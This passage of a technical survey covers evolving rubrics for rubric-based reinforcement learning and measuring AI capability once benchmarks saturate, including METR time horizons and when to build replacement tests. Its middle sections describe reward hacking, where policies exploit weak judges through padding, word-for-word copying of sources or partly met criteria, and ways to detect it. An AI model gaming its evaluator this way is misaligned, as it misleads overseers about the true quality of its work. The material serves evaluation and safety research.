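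Both kinds of inactive criterion may still be useful. When *RuACT* put an unmet criterion into the prompt, the model's success rate on it rose from 1% to 91%, so the model could meet the criterion but rarely did so unprompted. For criteria that every answer met, a second judge using a finer scale still found differences in quality 71% of the time, which the original criteria were too coarse to reward.

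### What starts a revision, and who writes it

The methods in *DR Tulu*, *Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics*, and *EvoRubrics* (Ding, Huang and colleagues, 2026) revise rubrics at every training step. RARE (Tian and colleagues) and RACE, from *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), revise them only once scores saturate.

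| Source | What starts a revision | Who writes the criteria | Baseline | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *DR Tulu*, Nov 2025 | Every step | GPT-4.1 | The initial criteria, kept fixed | Up to 2 |
| *Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics*, Feb 2026 | Every step | The policy | Rewards for correct answers, with no rubric | 1.3 (8B model), 0.9 (4B) |
| Ding and colleagues, June 2026 | Every step | A generator trained alongside the policy | Fixed human-written rubrics | 3.9 (8B), 8.9 (4B) |
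| Tian and colleagues, Oct 2026 | All eight answers get full marks on a criterion | GPT-5.4 | A fixed rubric for each request | 3.8 |
| Chen and colleagues, Oct 2026 | Too many groups of answers have uniformly high scores | The policy, in separate training phases | Fixed rubrics from GPT-4.1 | 2.0 |

For *DR Tulu*, GPT-4.1 reads the sampled answers and the material that the model being trained found while searching. It then writes positive criteria for strengths the rubric misses and negative ones for tricks, such as copying sources word for word to make citations look precise. After scoring, the system drops added criteria on which all answers tie and keeps those on which scores vary most. The advantage of these updated criteria over fixed ones grew during training, which is consistent with the fixed ones going stale.

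In *Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics*, the policy solves maths problems and also writes criteria for good reasoning. It is rewarded for the share of its criteria that distinguish between its attempts at a problem and tend to be met when the answer is correct. When the developers removed that reward, the policy's criteria became easier for it to satisfy, and its accuracy gradually fell behind. With the reward in place, rubric scores for reasoning fell during training while accuracy rose. Rubric scores from different stages of training are therefore not comparable, and only a fixed outside test can show progress.

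Ding and colleagues train the policy and the rubric generator as two small add-ons to the same base model. They reward the generator for rubrics that separate the answers, cover varied topics, resemble the human-written rubric and help the policy improve its drafts. Their 8.9-point gain is the largest in the table, but they ran each experiment only once. They also used the same judge model for training and testing, so some of the gain may come from fitting that judge.

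RARE replaces a criterion only when all eight answers get full marks on it. It replaces at most three at a time, and each replacement has the same maximum mark as the criterion it replaces. In one example, eight video scripts all covered the elements that the user requested. The replacement criterion was whether the ending explained the earlier clues, and one script scored zero because it presented its ghost as a fear of failure and left the supernatural events unexplained. Replacements restored differences in score 78% of the time. Criteria that penalised an observed flaw produced a gain of 3.8 points, compared with 2.0 for those that rewarded a desired quality. In a blind comparison of 60 pairs of scripts, human raters preferred RARE's script in 38 and the fixed-rubric one in 13.

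RACE first checks why a group's scores are tied. If the answers are nearly identical, a new rubric can't help, so RACE skips the group. If the answers differ, it stores the highest- and lowest-scoring ones for training the rubric writer. In 95.5% of the groups with exactly tied scores, every answer scored 0.8 or above, so the usual cause was criteria that had become too easy. The rubric writer is rewarded for widening the gap in the same direction as the old scores, which is a weakness because that direction may be little better than chance when the old scores were almost tied.

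*RuACT* offers a gentler option, splitting a saturated criterion into narrower ones that share its original weight. On four medical and scientific benchmarks, splitting alone raised the average score from 56.5 to 57.3, and also training the policy to meet the criteria that no answer had met raised it to 59.1.

Revising a rubric doesn't always help. When Tian and colleagues adapted *DR Tulu*'s method to video scripts, it scored 70.4, below the 72.0 for fixed rubrics. Ding and colleagues tested OnlineRubrics, an earlier method that writes criteria by comparing answers from two versions of the policy. It scored 8.0 on their main medical test, against 27.8 for fixed rubrics. Both teams were comparing these methods with their own and may have tuned the competing methods less carefully, but the results are a good reason to keep a fixed-rubric run for comparison.

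### Can a developer forecast how long a rubric will last?

Tian and colleagues plot the share of initial criteria that have given all eight answers full marks at least once. The curve rises throughout training and steepens later on, but it overstates how quickly criteria saturate. A criterion with an 80% pass rate has a 17% chance of passing all eight answers each time they are graded, so it can count as saturated through luck. The curve is also cumulative, so it can't fall. *RuACT* measures the share of inactive criteria separately at each checkpoint, and that share stayed between 59% and 61%. Criteria could still have moved from being met by no answer to being met by every answer without changing the total.

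Tian and colleagues' retest shows how much luck affects whether a criterion seems saturated. They generated fresh scripts at the end of the first pass through the training data and marked them on both the old and the new criteria. The old criteria had all seemed saturated, but they gave every script full marks in only 56% of cases. They left room for improvement in the other 44%, compared with 53% for their replacements. Many of the old criteria could therefore have stayed in use longer. Replacing a criterion only after every script in two consecutive groups gets full marks would avoid some of these premature revisions.

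A criterion's pass rate is a better basis for a forecast, and it can be calculated from the marks the judge already gives. Suppose the logit of the pass rate rises steadily with training, as it roughly does for benchmark scores over time. If the pass rate goes from 50% to 73% in 50 steps, the logit rises by 1. With eight answers per prompt, a criterion is inactive half the time when its pass rate is 92%, which is a logit of 2.4. It should reach that level about 120 steps after the first measurement. With 16 answers per prompt, it would take about 156 steps to become inactive half the time. These methods' developers did not test such forecasts, and a sudden change in the policy's behaviour would make them inaccurate.

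Replacement criteria also saturate. Tian and colleagues tracked 846 of them that left room for improvement when introduced, and 24.5% had saturated by the time the same prompt came up again in the second pass. At a constant rate, half would saturate after about 2.5 passes, which is longer than the whole training run.

Rubrics probably saturated faster as Chen and colleagues' policy improved. The policy trained for an average of 27.0 steps between rubric revisions in the first half of the run and 21.4 in the second. These intervals are an imperfect measure of rubric lifespan because the software adjusts its thresholds to aim for 25 steps. But that adjustment should have lengthened the intervals once they fell below 25, so it probably doesn't explain the drop.

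Revising a rubric slightly late seems to do little harm. In a controlled test, Tian and colleagues took a partly trained policy for each of three video types and continued training two copies, one with the original rubric and one with a revised rubric. The revised rubric's advantage was 0.12 points after 5 steps and 0.79 after 20. If that pattern holds elsewhere, a developer who checks pass rates every few steps doesn't need a precise forecast of when to revise.

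### Satisfied or gamed?

A high rubric score can mean that the answers are good or that the policy has found the judge's weak spots. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) splits the judge's score into three parts:

judge's score = true quality + bias + noise

Gaming is the rubric version of overoptimization: training raises the bias term, for example by making answers longer when the judge favours length. Evaluators can't detect it from the training score, because that score also rises when answers really improve.

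*Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a practical check for gaming. Every 20 training steps, a stronger judge from a different model family scores the same answers as the training judge, using the same rubric. A widening gap between the two judges' scores is the sign of gaming, because the gap would stay constant if the training judge were merely generous by a fixed amount.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, used a panel of three frontier models as the stronger judge. They took the criteria that the training judge marked as newly satisfied by the policy and measured the share that all three models rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science. With the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

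The damage also appeared on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark. The policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the other policy was still improving at its last checkpoint.

The panel is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a check that needs no outside judge. The policy writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and the developer measures how much less likely the policy would be to write the same answers without the rubric. This difference shrinks as the policy learns the rubric's criteria. The measure tracked the panel's scores in all four training runs, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97, and its best value came within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. The training judge's score peaked at or near the end of every run, so it never indicated when to stop.

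A policy can also get worse while genuinely meeting every criterion. Even when the policy was trained with the strong judge, judges using the rubric preferred it to the original model, but judges without a rubric preferred the original. The trained policy's answers were more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. Most criteria rewarded including something, and few penalised padding or false claims.

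These comparisons distinguish three situations that call for different repairs.

| Training judge | Stronger judge with the same rubric | Judges without a rubric | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores near the top | Agrees | Prefer the new policy | Write finer criteria |
| Scores rising | Scores flat | Not needed | Stop, and improve the judge |
| Scores rising | Scores rising | Prefer the old policy | Add what the rubric leaves out |

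If scores are high because the policy is exploiting the judge, renewing the criteria would be a mistake, because the policy would keep exploiting the same judge under the new criteria.

### When the policy outgrows the judge

Judge models, like reward models, have more trouble with answers of similar quality, which tend to become more common as a policy improves. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that judge models were about 200% more inconsistent on such answers. Human graders were often inconsistent on complex tasks too. In Chen and colleagues' training run, the typical spread of scores within a group shrank from 0.073 to 0.064, so the judge's task probably got harder.

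A judge doesn't have to be more capable than the policy, however. Checking whether an answer meets a specific criterion is often easier than writing a good answer. *DR Tulu* replaced the GPT models with Qwen3-8B, the model its policy started from, and after 1,000 steps the policy had still gained 4.4 points, compared with 5.7 with the GPT models. Chen and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter policy with a 1.7-billion-parameter judge.

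The judge's accuracy seems to matter more than the policy's size. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical experiment using the weak judge and policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters. The share of wrongly credited criteria started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points, much as it had with the original 7-billion-parameter policy. These policies were all far below the frontier, so the result may not hold for a policy that can deliberately mislead its judge.

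Better-written criteria would help weak judges. About a third of the wrongly given credits went to answers that met only some of the requirements in a criterion, so splitting such criteria into single requirements should remove many of the errors. Splitting criteria won't help when the judge can't assess the work at all. *Rubrics on Trial* (2026) gives complex code as an example and suggests running the code to check it.

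### Why a new judge breaks the old scores

Replacing the judge can change scores even if the answers stay the same. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compared judges from two model families on four datasets. Among the Qwen3 models, only the step from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters gave a reliable improvement, and successive releases of MiniMax's models gave none. Stronger judges still favoured longer answers and were still influenced by answer order, though less so.

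Mahmoud and colleagues' error rates show how much changing the judge can shift scores. On science answers, GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited 19.8% of criteria and wrongly rejected 4.4%, so it credited 15.4 percentage points more than the panel did. For GPT-OSS-120B, the better judge, the difference was 3.1 points. Switching from GPT-4o-mini to GPT-OSS-120B would lower the share of credited criteria by about 12 points, even if the answers stayed the same. On medical answers, the drop would be about 2 points.

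A developer should save answers from each stage of training and have the new judge mark them all again. Subtracting a fixed correction from the old scores wouldn't be enough, because the size of the error depends on the subject and grows as the policy exploits the judge. Yang and colleagues also recommend publishing results for separate parts of the data, tests for known biases and a record of how the system extracted each verdict.

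### Objections to constant revision

One objection is that rubrics take a lot of resources to use. *Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence* (2026) found that rubric training used the most resources per step of its baselines, because the judge marks every answer on every criterion. Revising rubrics can add little to this, though. RARE's criterion-by-criterion changes increased the number of model calls by 7.8%, and occasional changes to a rubric shared across prompts increased it by only 0.3%.

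Waiting for saturation before updating rubrics can also save work. RACE made 200 rubric updates for every 500 policy updates, while the fixed schedule it was compared with made 500. When Chen and colleagues put their own method on a fixed schedule, its average score fell from 73.0 to 71.3, so in their experiments waiting for saturation also improved results.

New criteria can also contradict old ones. When the same social-intelligence study applied *DR Tulu*'s method to humour detection, the generator copied two existing criteria word for word but with the opposite sign. An answer that met one of these criteria gained a point from the original and lost it from the copy, so the two cancelled out. Checking for duplicates before scoring would catch exact copies, but subtler contradictions are harder to detect.

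A more serious worry is that the goal drifts as criteria change. Ding and colleagues tested this by removing the human-written rubrics from their generator's training. The policy still scored 34.0 on the main medical test, compared with 36.6 for the full method. But on a medical benchmark it hadn't trained on, it scored only 41.7, below both the full method (60.5) and the untrained model (56.0). Training on the fixed human rubrics did little better there, scoring 42.2. The best results came from letting the criteria change while rewarding the generator for staying close to the human ones.

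Other methods limit drift by restricting which criteria can change. *DR Tulu* keeps its initial criteria throughout, and RARE doesn't change any criterion that still distinguishes between answers. These restrictions don't guarantee that the new criteria measure anything worthwhile, so a developer still needs a fixed test that isn't used in training.

Letting the model being graded write its own criteria seems especially risky, because it could choose criteria that are easy for it to meet. The reasoning method described above guards against this by counting only criteria associated with correct answers, so it works only where correct answers are available. *EvoRubric* (2026), a different method from Ding and colleagues' despite the name, has a frozen copy of the original policy check each new criterion. It also favours sets of criteria that rank the answers in similar ways. The frozen copy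 can't drift, but it still misses what the original model missed, and criteria from the same model may agree because they share a mistake. Ding and colleagues warn that training a policy and its evaluator from one base model could amplify biases common to both.

*RubricArmor* (2026) instead repairs exploitable criteria before training begins, leaving the policy fewer loopholes. It presents this as a complement to safeguards during training. But even a perfectly worded criterion becomes inactive once every answer meets it, so rubrics still need to be renewed.

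## What can still be learned from a test that models have outgrown?

A test that models have outgrown still sets a lower limit on what they can do, but it no longer sets an upper limit, which safety decisions often depend on. Researchers can recover some information by reading how models solved the tasks, requiring them to succeed more reliably, or comparing their costs. These methods can help compare models, but none has yet given a dependable upper limit.

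### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR's time-horizon suite is a good case because METR kept publishing estimates and their uncertainty as models outgrew it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the time-horizon measure. The suite's tasks are mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a task's length is the time a skilled person needs to complete it. For most tasks, METR pays people to attempt the task and takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, report that for 29% of tasks the length is an expert's estimate instead.

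A model attempts each task several times, and a program marks every attempt as a pass or a fail. METR then fits a curve to the results:

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here p is the chance of success on a task of length t, σ is the S-shaped function used earlier, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. At t = h the chance is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The task length at which the curve predicts some other success rate q is

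h × (1/q − 1)^(1/β)

People often misread time horizons. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures task difficulty, and that models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean that a model has a 50% chance of solving each two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but of the tasks lasting between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest.

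### The January 2026 expansion

By the end of 2025, METR's task suite had too few long tasks to measure the best models well. In January 2026 METR revised 53 tasks, removed 15 and added 73, which took the total from 170 to 228. The number of tasks lasting eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had timed people on only 5 of those and estimated the lengths of the other 26.

The expansion made the estimates more precise. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end of the 95% interval fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. The estimates also changed, although the models were the same. GPT-5's estimated horizon rose by 55%, while that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. The estimated doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131.

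The extra precision lasted only until METR added the next leading model, Claude Opus 4.6, in February. By early March, after METR had corrected a curve-fitting error, the upper end of that model's interval was 5.5 times the central estimate.

| Model | 50% horizon | Upper end of 95% interval | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 1 hour 46 minutes | 1.8 |
| o3 | 2 hours 1 minute | 3 hours 21 minutes | 1.7 |
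| GPT-5 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 8 hours | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 12 hours 9 minutes | 2.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 66 hours | 5.5 |

In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. Other researchers have adopted that cutoff. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), for example, excludes every model with a 50% horizon above 16 hours from its trend fit.

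### Why the upper side is open

The suite has no tasks longer than 30 hours. Successes on shorter tasks can rule out a low horizon, but only failures on long tasks can set an upper limit. METR estimates Opus 4.6's horizon at 12 hours for 50% success and about 70 minutes for 80%, which implies a slope (β) of about 0.6. With that slope, a model with a 12-hour horizon should solve a 30-hour task 37% of the time, and a model with a 66-hour horizon should solve it just over 60% of the time. On ten such tasks, the first model should solve about four and the second about six, a difference that could easily be due to luck.

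With so few informative tasks, a handful can change the estimate substantially. When METR recalculated the horizons using only its private tasks, most changed by 5% to 10%, but the horizon for Opus 4.6 fell from about 12 hours to just over 7. Almost all of that drop came from removing five public machine-learning problems from RE-Bench, on which the model had scored highly. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR considers the scores legitimate.

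Task lengths are least certain for the longest tasks. METR calculates that 80% of its estimated lengths are within a factor of four of the true value. The longest listed times probably include many overestimates, which would inflate the horizons of the strongest models. A rough correction lowers Opus 4.6's horizon by 25% to 40%, though METR is very uncertain about the size of this effect.

The trend in METR's time horizons is much more reliable than any single estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertain task lengths and for people's failed attempts. Counting the failed attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%, but every variation changed the doubling time by less than 10%. An error that affects every model's horizon by the same proportion doesn't change the growth rate. However, the reanalysis couldn't test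 whether METR had assigned stronger people to the harder tasks, which could bias the doubling time too.

Even an accurate time horizon can mislead, because multiplying task length by the same factor doesn't always add the same amount of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long are about equally hard for models, so raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. They see no reason to expect tasks longer than 30 hours to follow the same pattern as shorter ones. Extending the fitted curve past the longest tasks in the suite therefore means guessing how difficulty increases with task length, as well as how models will improve.

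### Why safety decisions need tests that models fail

Suppose that any model that can carry out a certain attack can also solve a certain test problem. A model that can't solve the problem then can't carry out the attack. But a model that can solve it may still be unable to carry out the attack, which may need other skills as well. Only a failure on the test can therefore support the claim that a model is safe.

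The same point holds when tests are imperfect. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a new model has a dangerous ability. Models with the ability pass the test 99% of the time, and models without it pass 5% of the time. If the new model fails, that chance drops to about 0.3%. Now suppose that models without the ability have improved and pass 95% of the time. The new model will almost certainly pass, and a pass raises the chance that it has the ability only from 20% to about 21%.

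METR used upper limits in this way when it assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, extrapolating capability trends to bound the risk from models developed over the following six months. The first version of the suite gave Codex-Max's time horizon an upper limit of 6 hours 51 minutes. With a doubling time of 131 days, horizons grow 2.6-fold in six months, so that limit would rise to about 18 hours. The same calculation for Opus 4.6 gives about 170 hours. That is more than four weeks of full-time work, so this limit can't rule out an AI completing a month-long project alone, though one of 18 hours could.

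Benchmarks that can set upper limits on what models can do are arguably running out. Models pass the tests that used to reassure people, and replacements are harder to build because they need longer tasks. Timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of expert work. In April, Lee (2026) warned in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's chart might soon be obsolete. Some alternatives to benchmarks are weakening too. METR (2026) reported in February that many developers now run AI agents on several tasks at once, which makes it harder to measure how much time AI saves them on each.

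The argument is strongest for tasks that a program can score. Models still fail many tasks that need a human judge, so testers can still use these tasks to set upper limits on a model's ability, though more slowly and less exactly. A model can also fail because the testers gave it poor tools, as GPT-6 Astra's two very different results on ARC-AGI-3 show. An upper limit therefore holds only if the testers got close to the model's best possible performance.

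### METR's November update

METR published the next version of its time-horizon chart on 20 November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new suite includes tasks far longer than the old ones and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment and colleagues also introduce a separate capability measure, MCI, with its own statistical model.

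With the longer tasks, the test could measure the best models again. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon still doubles about every 3.6 months. If a work week means 40 hours, the reported horizon falls between Cotra's two forecasts for the end of 2026, which were 24 hours and over 100 hours.

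It also suggests that the old suite's central estimate for Opus 4.6 was reasonable despite its very wide interval. An increase from 12 hours in February to 40 hours for a model released in September is a doubling about every four months, which is close to the reported trend. This is only a rough check, because the two figures come from different tasks.

Models did much worse on tasks that depend on judgement. In one test they designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another they scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. These tasks can still show what models lack, but nobody can score them automatically, and a low score depends partly on the graders' standards.

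Adding much longer tasks may not extend the scale for long. Cotra (2026) points out in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that people usually divide a project of several months into smaller pieces. If models can reliably do 80-hour tasks and manage the division, they might make progress on projects of almost any size, and a 500-hour horizon would then mean little more than a 100-hour one. Cotra doubts that this will fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly could itself take two months. A colleague of hers has suggested measuring difficulty by how long a large team would need.

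A cheaper way to measure task length would help only partly. *BRIDGE* (2026) estimates lengths from models' results, which avoids timing people. But results can't show how hard a task is if every model fails it, and those are the tasks we need to set an upper limit.

### Reading how models solved the tasks

A score records only whether a model succeeded, while the *transcript*, the full record of the model's reasoning, messages and tool use, also shows how it approached the task. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tested whether transcripts of solved tasks can reveal how a model will do on harder ones.

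The researchers recreated saturation using past models. For each half-year, they called a task saturated if the three strongest models from the previous half-year had all solved it. They set aside the remaining tasks and used item response theory to measure each newer model's true capability on them. The prediction methods saw only correct solutions to saturated tasks, so they could not tell models apart by score.

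In the best method, pairwise judging, a judge model read two correct solutions to the same task, in both orders, and guessed which came from the more capable model. The method converted these guesses into a capability estimate, using comparisons among older models of known capability for calibration. The main test covered 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026 on tasks in science, mathematics, coding and cybersecurity.

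| Method | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| Scores only | 1.37 |
| Transcript embeddings (numerical summaries of the text) | 1.01 |
| A judge scoring one transcript at a time | 1.01 |
| Simple features, such as length | 0.86 |
| Pairwise judging | 0.26 |

Pairwise judging cut the squared error 5.3-fold, so the typical error fell from about 1.2 units of capability to 0.5. In coding, the typical error was a little under 0.4, but the eight coding models from early 2026 spanned only about one unit. The method can therefore show that a new model is clearly better than last year's, but it will often misrank models that are close in capability.

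The 5.3-fold improvement also looks less impressive because the baseline assumes no progress. The scores-only method gives every new model the average capability of the previous half-year's models. By the study's overall estimates, the average coding model gained about 1.2 units from early to late 2025. Assuming the same gain again would have predicted the early-2026 models with a squared error of about 0.14, the same as pairwise judging's average for coding over both periods. But a trend can't distinguish between new models, so pairwise judging had much more to add for the late-2025 coding models, which spanned two units.

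The reasoning in a transcript was often the most useful part. Hiding it made the squared error three to four times as large in coding, cybersecurity and science. This is a practical problem because companies often don't show their models' full reasoning. Even with reasoning hidden for every model, though, pairwise judging in coding beat the baseline on all six closed models the researchers tried, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

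The method was less reliable in mathematics and science, where it failed to beat the baseline in four of ten historical tests. Its worst failure came in early 2025, with the first reasoning models in the study. In mathematics, the squared error was 0.24 for three ordinary models and 6.20 for five reasoning models. The judge underestimated the reasoning models by 2.1 to 3.0 units. For comparison, the best mathematics model in the study improved by about 3 units between early 2024 and late 2025. Removing the reasoning text eliminated only about half the error, so unfamiliar text was only part of the problem.

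This is the worst kind of error for safety, because an upper limit matters most when a new type of model is much more capable than expected, and that is when the method's estimates were far too low. The judge did well on more capable models of a familiar type, and its error didn't grow with their lead over older models. Transcripts therefore seem useful for tracking steady progress on a saturated test, but a developer shouldn't use them to rule out an ability.

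### Demanding more reliable success

Another option is to keep the tasks and raise the standard. Suppose one model solves each task 95% of the time and another 99%, so their scores differ by only 4 points. If a task counts as solved only when all eight attempts succeed, the scores become 66% and 92%.

This works only if the failures are spread across tasks. If the first model always fails the same 5% of tasks, its score stays at 95% however many attempts are required. In METR's data, failures are more concentrated on particular tasks than its standard model assumes. Nguyen and Fithian found that a model's attempts at a task all had the same result 83% of the time, compared with about 60% if the attempts were independent.

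The 80% horizon is easier to estimate than the 50% one because it falls among shorter tasks, where the suite has more data. METR could still estimate it for Claude Mythos Preview. For Opus 4.6, the 80% horizon was about a tenth of the 50% one. At a doubling time of 131 days, the 80% horizon would take 14 or 15 months to reach the length of Opus 4.6's 50% horizon. *BRIDGE* puts the 80% horizon at about a third of the 50% one, which would reduce that time to about seven months.

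Higher standards quickly become impractical. The table shows what METR's fitted curve implies for Opus 4.6.

| Success rate | Time horizon |
|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours |
| 80% | 70 minutes |
| 90% | 18 minutes |
| 95% | 5 minutes |
| 99% | 20 seconds |

The last figure is almost meaningless, because it depends on a few odd failures on very easy tasks. METR refitted the curve as if Opus 4.6 had solved every task shorter than 15 minutes. The 50% horizon fell to 9 hours, and the 80% horizon rose to just over 2 hours. The new curve implies a 99% horizon of around 4 minutes, more than ten times the original. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon, because estimating one would require many more very short tasks, and the result would be more sensitive to broken tasks.

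Even a few faulty tasks can prevent a test from showing that a model rarely fails. To show with 95% confidence that a model fails less than 1% of the time, a tester needs 299 independent tasks without a single failure. If 1% of the tasks have wrong answers or broken scoring, even a perfect model will be marked as failing about three of them. For a perfect model to have a 95% chance of passing all 299, no more than about one task in 5,800 can be faulty. Gema and colleagues estimated that about one in 15 MMLU questions is faulty.

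### Cost, time and the last unsolved tasks

Two models that both solve nearly every task on a test may need very different amounts of money or time to do so. A fair way to compare their costs is by cost per solved task, the average cost of an attempt divided by the success rate. A model that costs $2 per attempt and succeeds 95% of the time costs $2.11 per solved task, while one that costs $0.50 and succeeds 90% of the time costs $0.56. Someone choosing a model for routine work would learn more from these costs than from the five-point difference in scores.

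Cost comparisons need a fixed setup and a fixed date, because prices change even when the model doesn't. Completion times are also hard to compare, and METR doesn't publish them because they vary greatly with the company running the model and the program around it. Counting the tokens or actions a model uses avoids some of these problems. All of these measures are poor guides to the hardest thing a model can do, because a small, cheap model can be more efficient than a stronger one on easy tasks.

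The few tasks that models still fail are the only part of an old test that can set an upper limit on what a model can do. By Cotra's count, Opus 4.6 reliably solved only four of the 19 longest software tasks on METR's suite before the November update, so the other 15 could still show improvement. Fifteen tasks are too few for a precise score, but a developer could read every failed attempt and find out what went wrong.

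Someone must also check that the remaining tasks are sound, because faulty tasks cause a growing share of failures as models improve. Suppose 15 tasks in a 500-task benchmark are impossible. A model that solves 95% of the sound tasks fails about 24 of them, so faulty tasks cause 38% of its failures. If a model solves 99% of the sound tasks, faulty tasks cause about 75% of its failures. Without this check, a developer could easily mistake those failures for evidence that the model lacks an ability.

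## When should work on a replacement begin?

Work on a replacement should begin long before the old test looks saturated. Suppose the *lead time*, from the decision to build a new test until it is validated and in use, is eight months. If models improve at their usual pace and a gap with no usable test is nine times as bad as finishing early, work should start when the best model scores only about 44% on the old test.

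### Balancing an early test against a gap

A developer who finishes a new test too early has paid for it sooner than necessary and given its tasks more time to leak. Its first scores may also be too close to zero to mean much. Let h be the loss for each month the new test is ready while the old one still works. If the new test is late, the developer has to make release and training decisions without a working test, and we call the loss for each such month u.

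Let F(t) be the chance that the old test has saturated by month t. Suppose the developer plans to finish in month t and considers taking one month more. With probability 1 − F(t) the old test still works, and waiting saves h. With probability F(t) it has already saturated, and waiting costs u. The developer should keep delaying until the two balance:

h × (1 − F(t)) = u × F(t), so F(t) = h / (h + u)

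The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a gap is nine times as bad as being early (u = 9h), so the new test should be ready when there is a 10% chance that the old one has saturated. The median forecast for saturation is 10 months away, with a log standard deviation of 0.4, which puts about two-thirds of the probability between 6.7 and 14.9 months. The 10th percentile is 10 × e^(−1.28 × 0.4), or about 6 months, so with a lead time of 8 months, work should have begun 2 months ago.

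| New test ready in | Chance the old one has already saturated | Expected cost, in units of h |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1% | 6.9 |
| 6 months | 10% | 5.8 |
| 8 months | 29% | 7.6 |
| 10 months | 50% | 13.5 |
| 12 months | 68% | 23.3 |

Aiming for the median date more than doubles the expected cost. But starting two months later than ideal raises it to only about 30% above the minimum, so a late start is still well worthwhile.

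The ratio of u to h is a judgement, and the target depends heavily on it. If the two costs were equal, the target would be the median. If a gap were 99 times as costly, the target would be the 1st percentile, just under 4 months away. Tests for dangerous abilities probably belong nearer that end, because many safety commitments take effect only when a model crosses a capability threshold. Open Philanthropy points out that such commitments depend on accurate evaluations.

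Uncertainty about the lead time matters less. If the new test has a 50% chance of taking 8 months, a 25% chance of taking 6 and a 25% chance of taking 10, the ideal start moves less than two weeks earlier.

### How a possible jump moves the date

The example assumes that models keep improving at the same rate. Outsiders can take months to recognise a change in that rate, so a developer often has to plan while only suspecting one. If the rate doubled, the time left would halve. A lasting 5-point jump on the Epoch Capabilities Index would make saturation come 4 months earlier.

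| Belief about progress | New test needed in | Work should have begun |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 6 months | 2 months ago |
| 20% chance that growth has doubled | 4.5 months | 3.5 months ago |
| 50% chance that growth has doubled | 3.5 months | 4.5 months ago |
| Growth has certainly doubled | 3 months | 5 months ago |
| A lasting 5-point jump | 2 months | 6 months ago |

A one-in-five chance that growth will double makes the start date earlier by half as much as certainty of doubling would. This is because the rule depends on the early tail of the forecast, where even an unlikely acceleration adds a lot of probability. It is therefore a mistake to wait for proof of an acceleration, especially for a laboratory whose unreleased models already show possible signs of one.

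### Turning the date into a score

A developer can restate the rule as the score at which to start work on the replacement. The table assumes the typical slope and growth rate from the forecasting section, the cost ratio and spread from the illustration, and saturation at 90%.

| Lead time | Start when the best score reaches | If growth has doubled |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 73% | 44% |
| 6 months | 59% | 19% |
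| 8 months | 44% | 6% |
| 12 months | 19% | Under 1% |

If a test takes a year to build and the rate of improvement has doubled, work on its successor should start as soon as the test is released. These figures are rough because actual rates vary and faulty tasks lower the highest achievable score. They are still a better guide than waiting for high scores, which is far too late when a replacement takes eight months to build.

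### How long does a new test take to build?

There are few public figures on how long it takes to replace an evaluation, and METR's are the most useful. It published its original task suite in March 2025, an expanded version in January 2026 and the next version that November, about ten months apart. In its February 2026 progress report, METR noted that contractors had mostly needed 8 hours or less for the original tasks, and that it had to build longer ones. The new suite came nine months later, but the old one had stopped giving reliable estimates for the strongest models by May, so METR had no suite that could measure them reliably for about six months.

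Finding programmers to time on long tasks seems harder than paying them. Lee reports that METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on one 160-hour task costs at least $8,000. At that rate, timing two people on each of fifty 32-hour tasks would cost at least $160,000, which is a lot for a nonprofit but little for a frontier laboratory. A 160-hour task takes four weeks of full-time work, and Lee suspects that many experienced programmers would have to quit their jobs to attempt one. Several people can work in parallel, but timing a task that long would still take at least four weeks.

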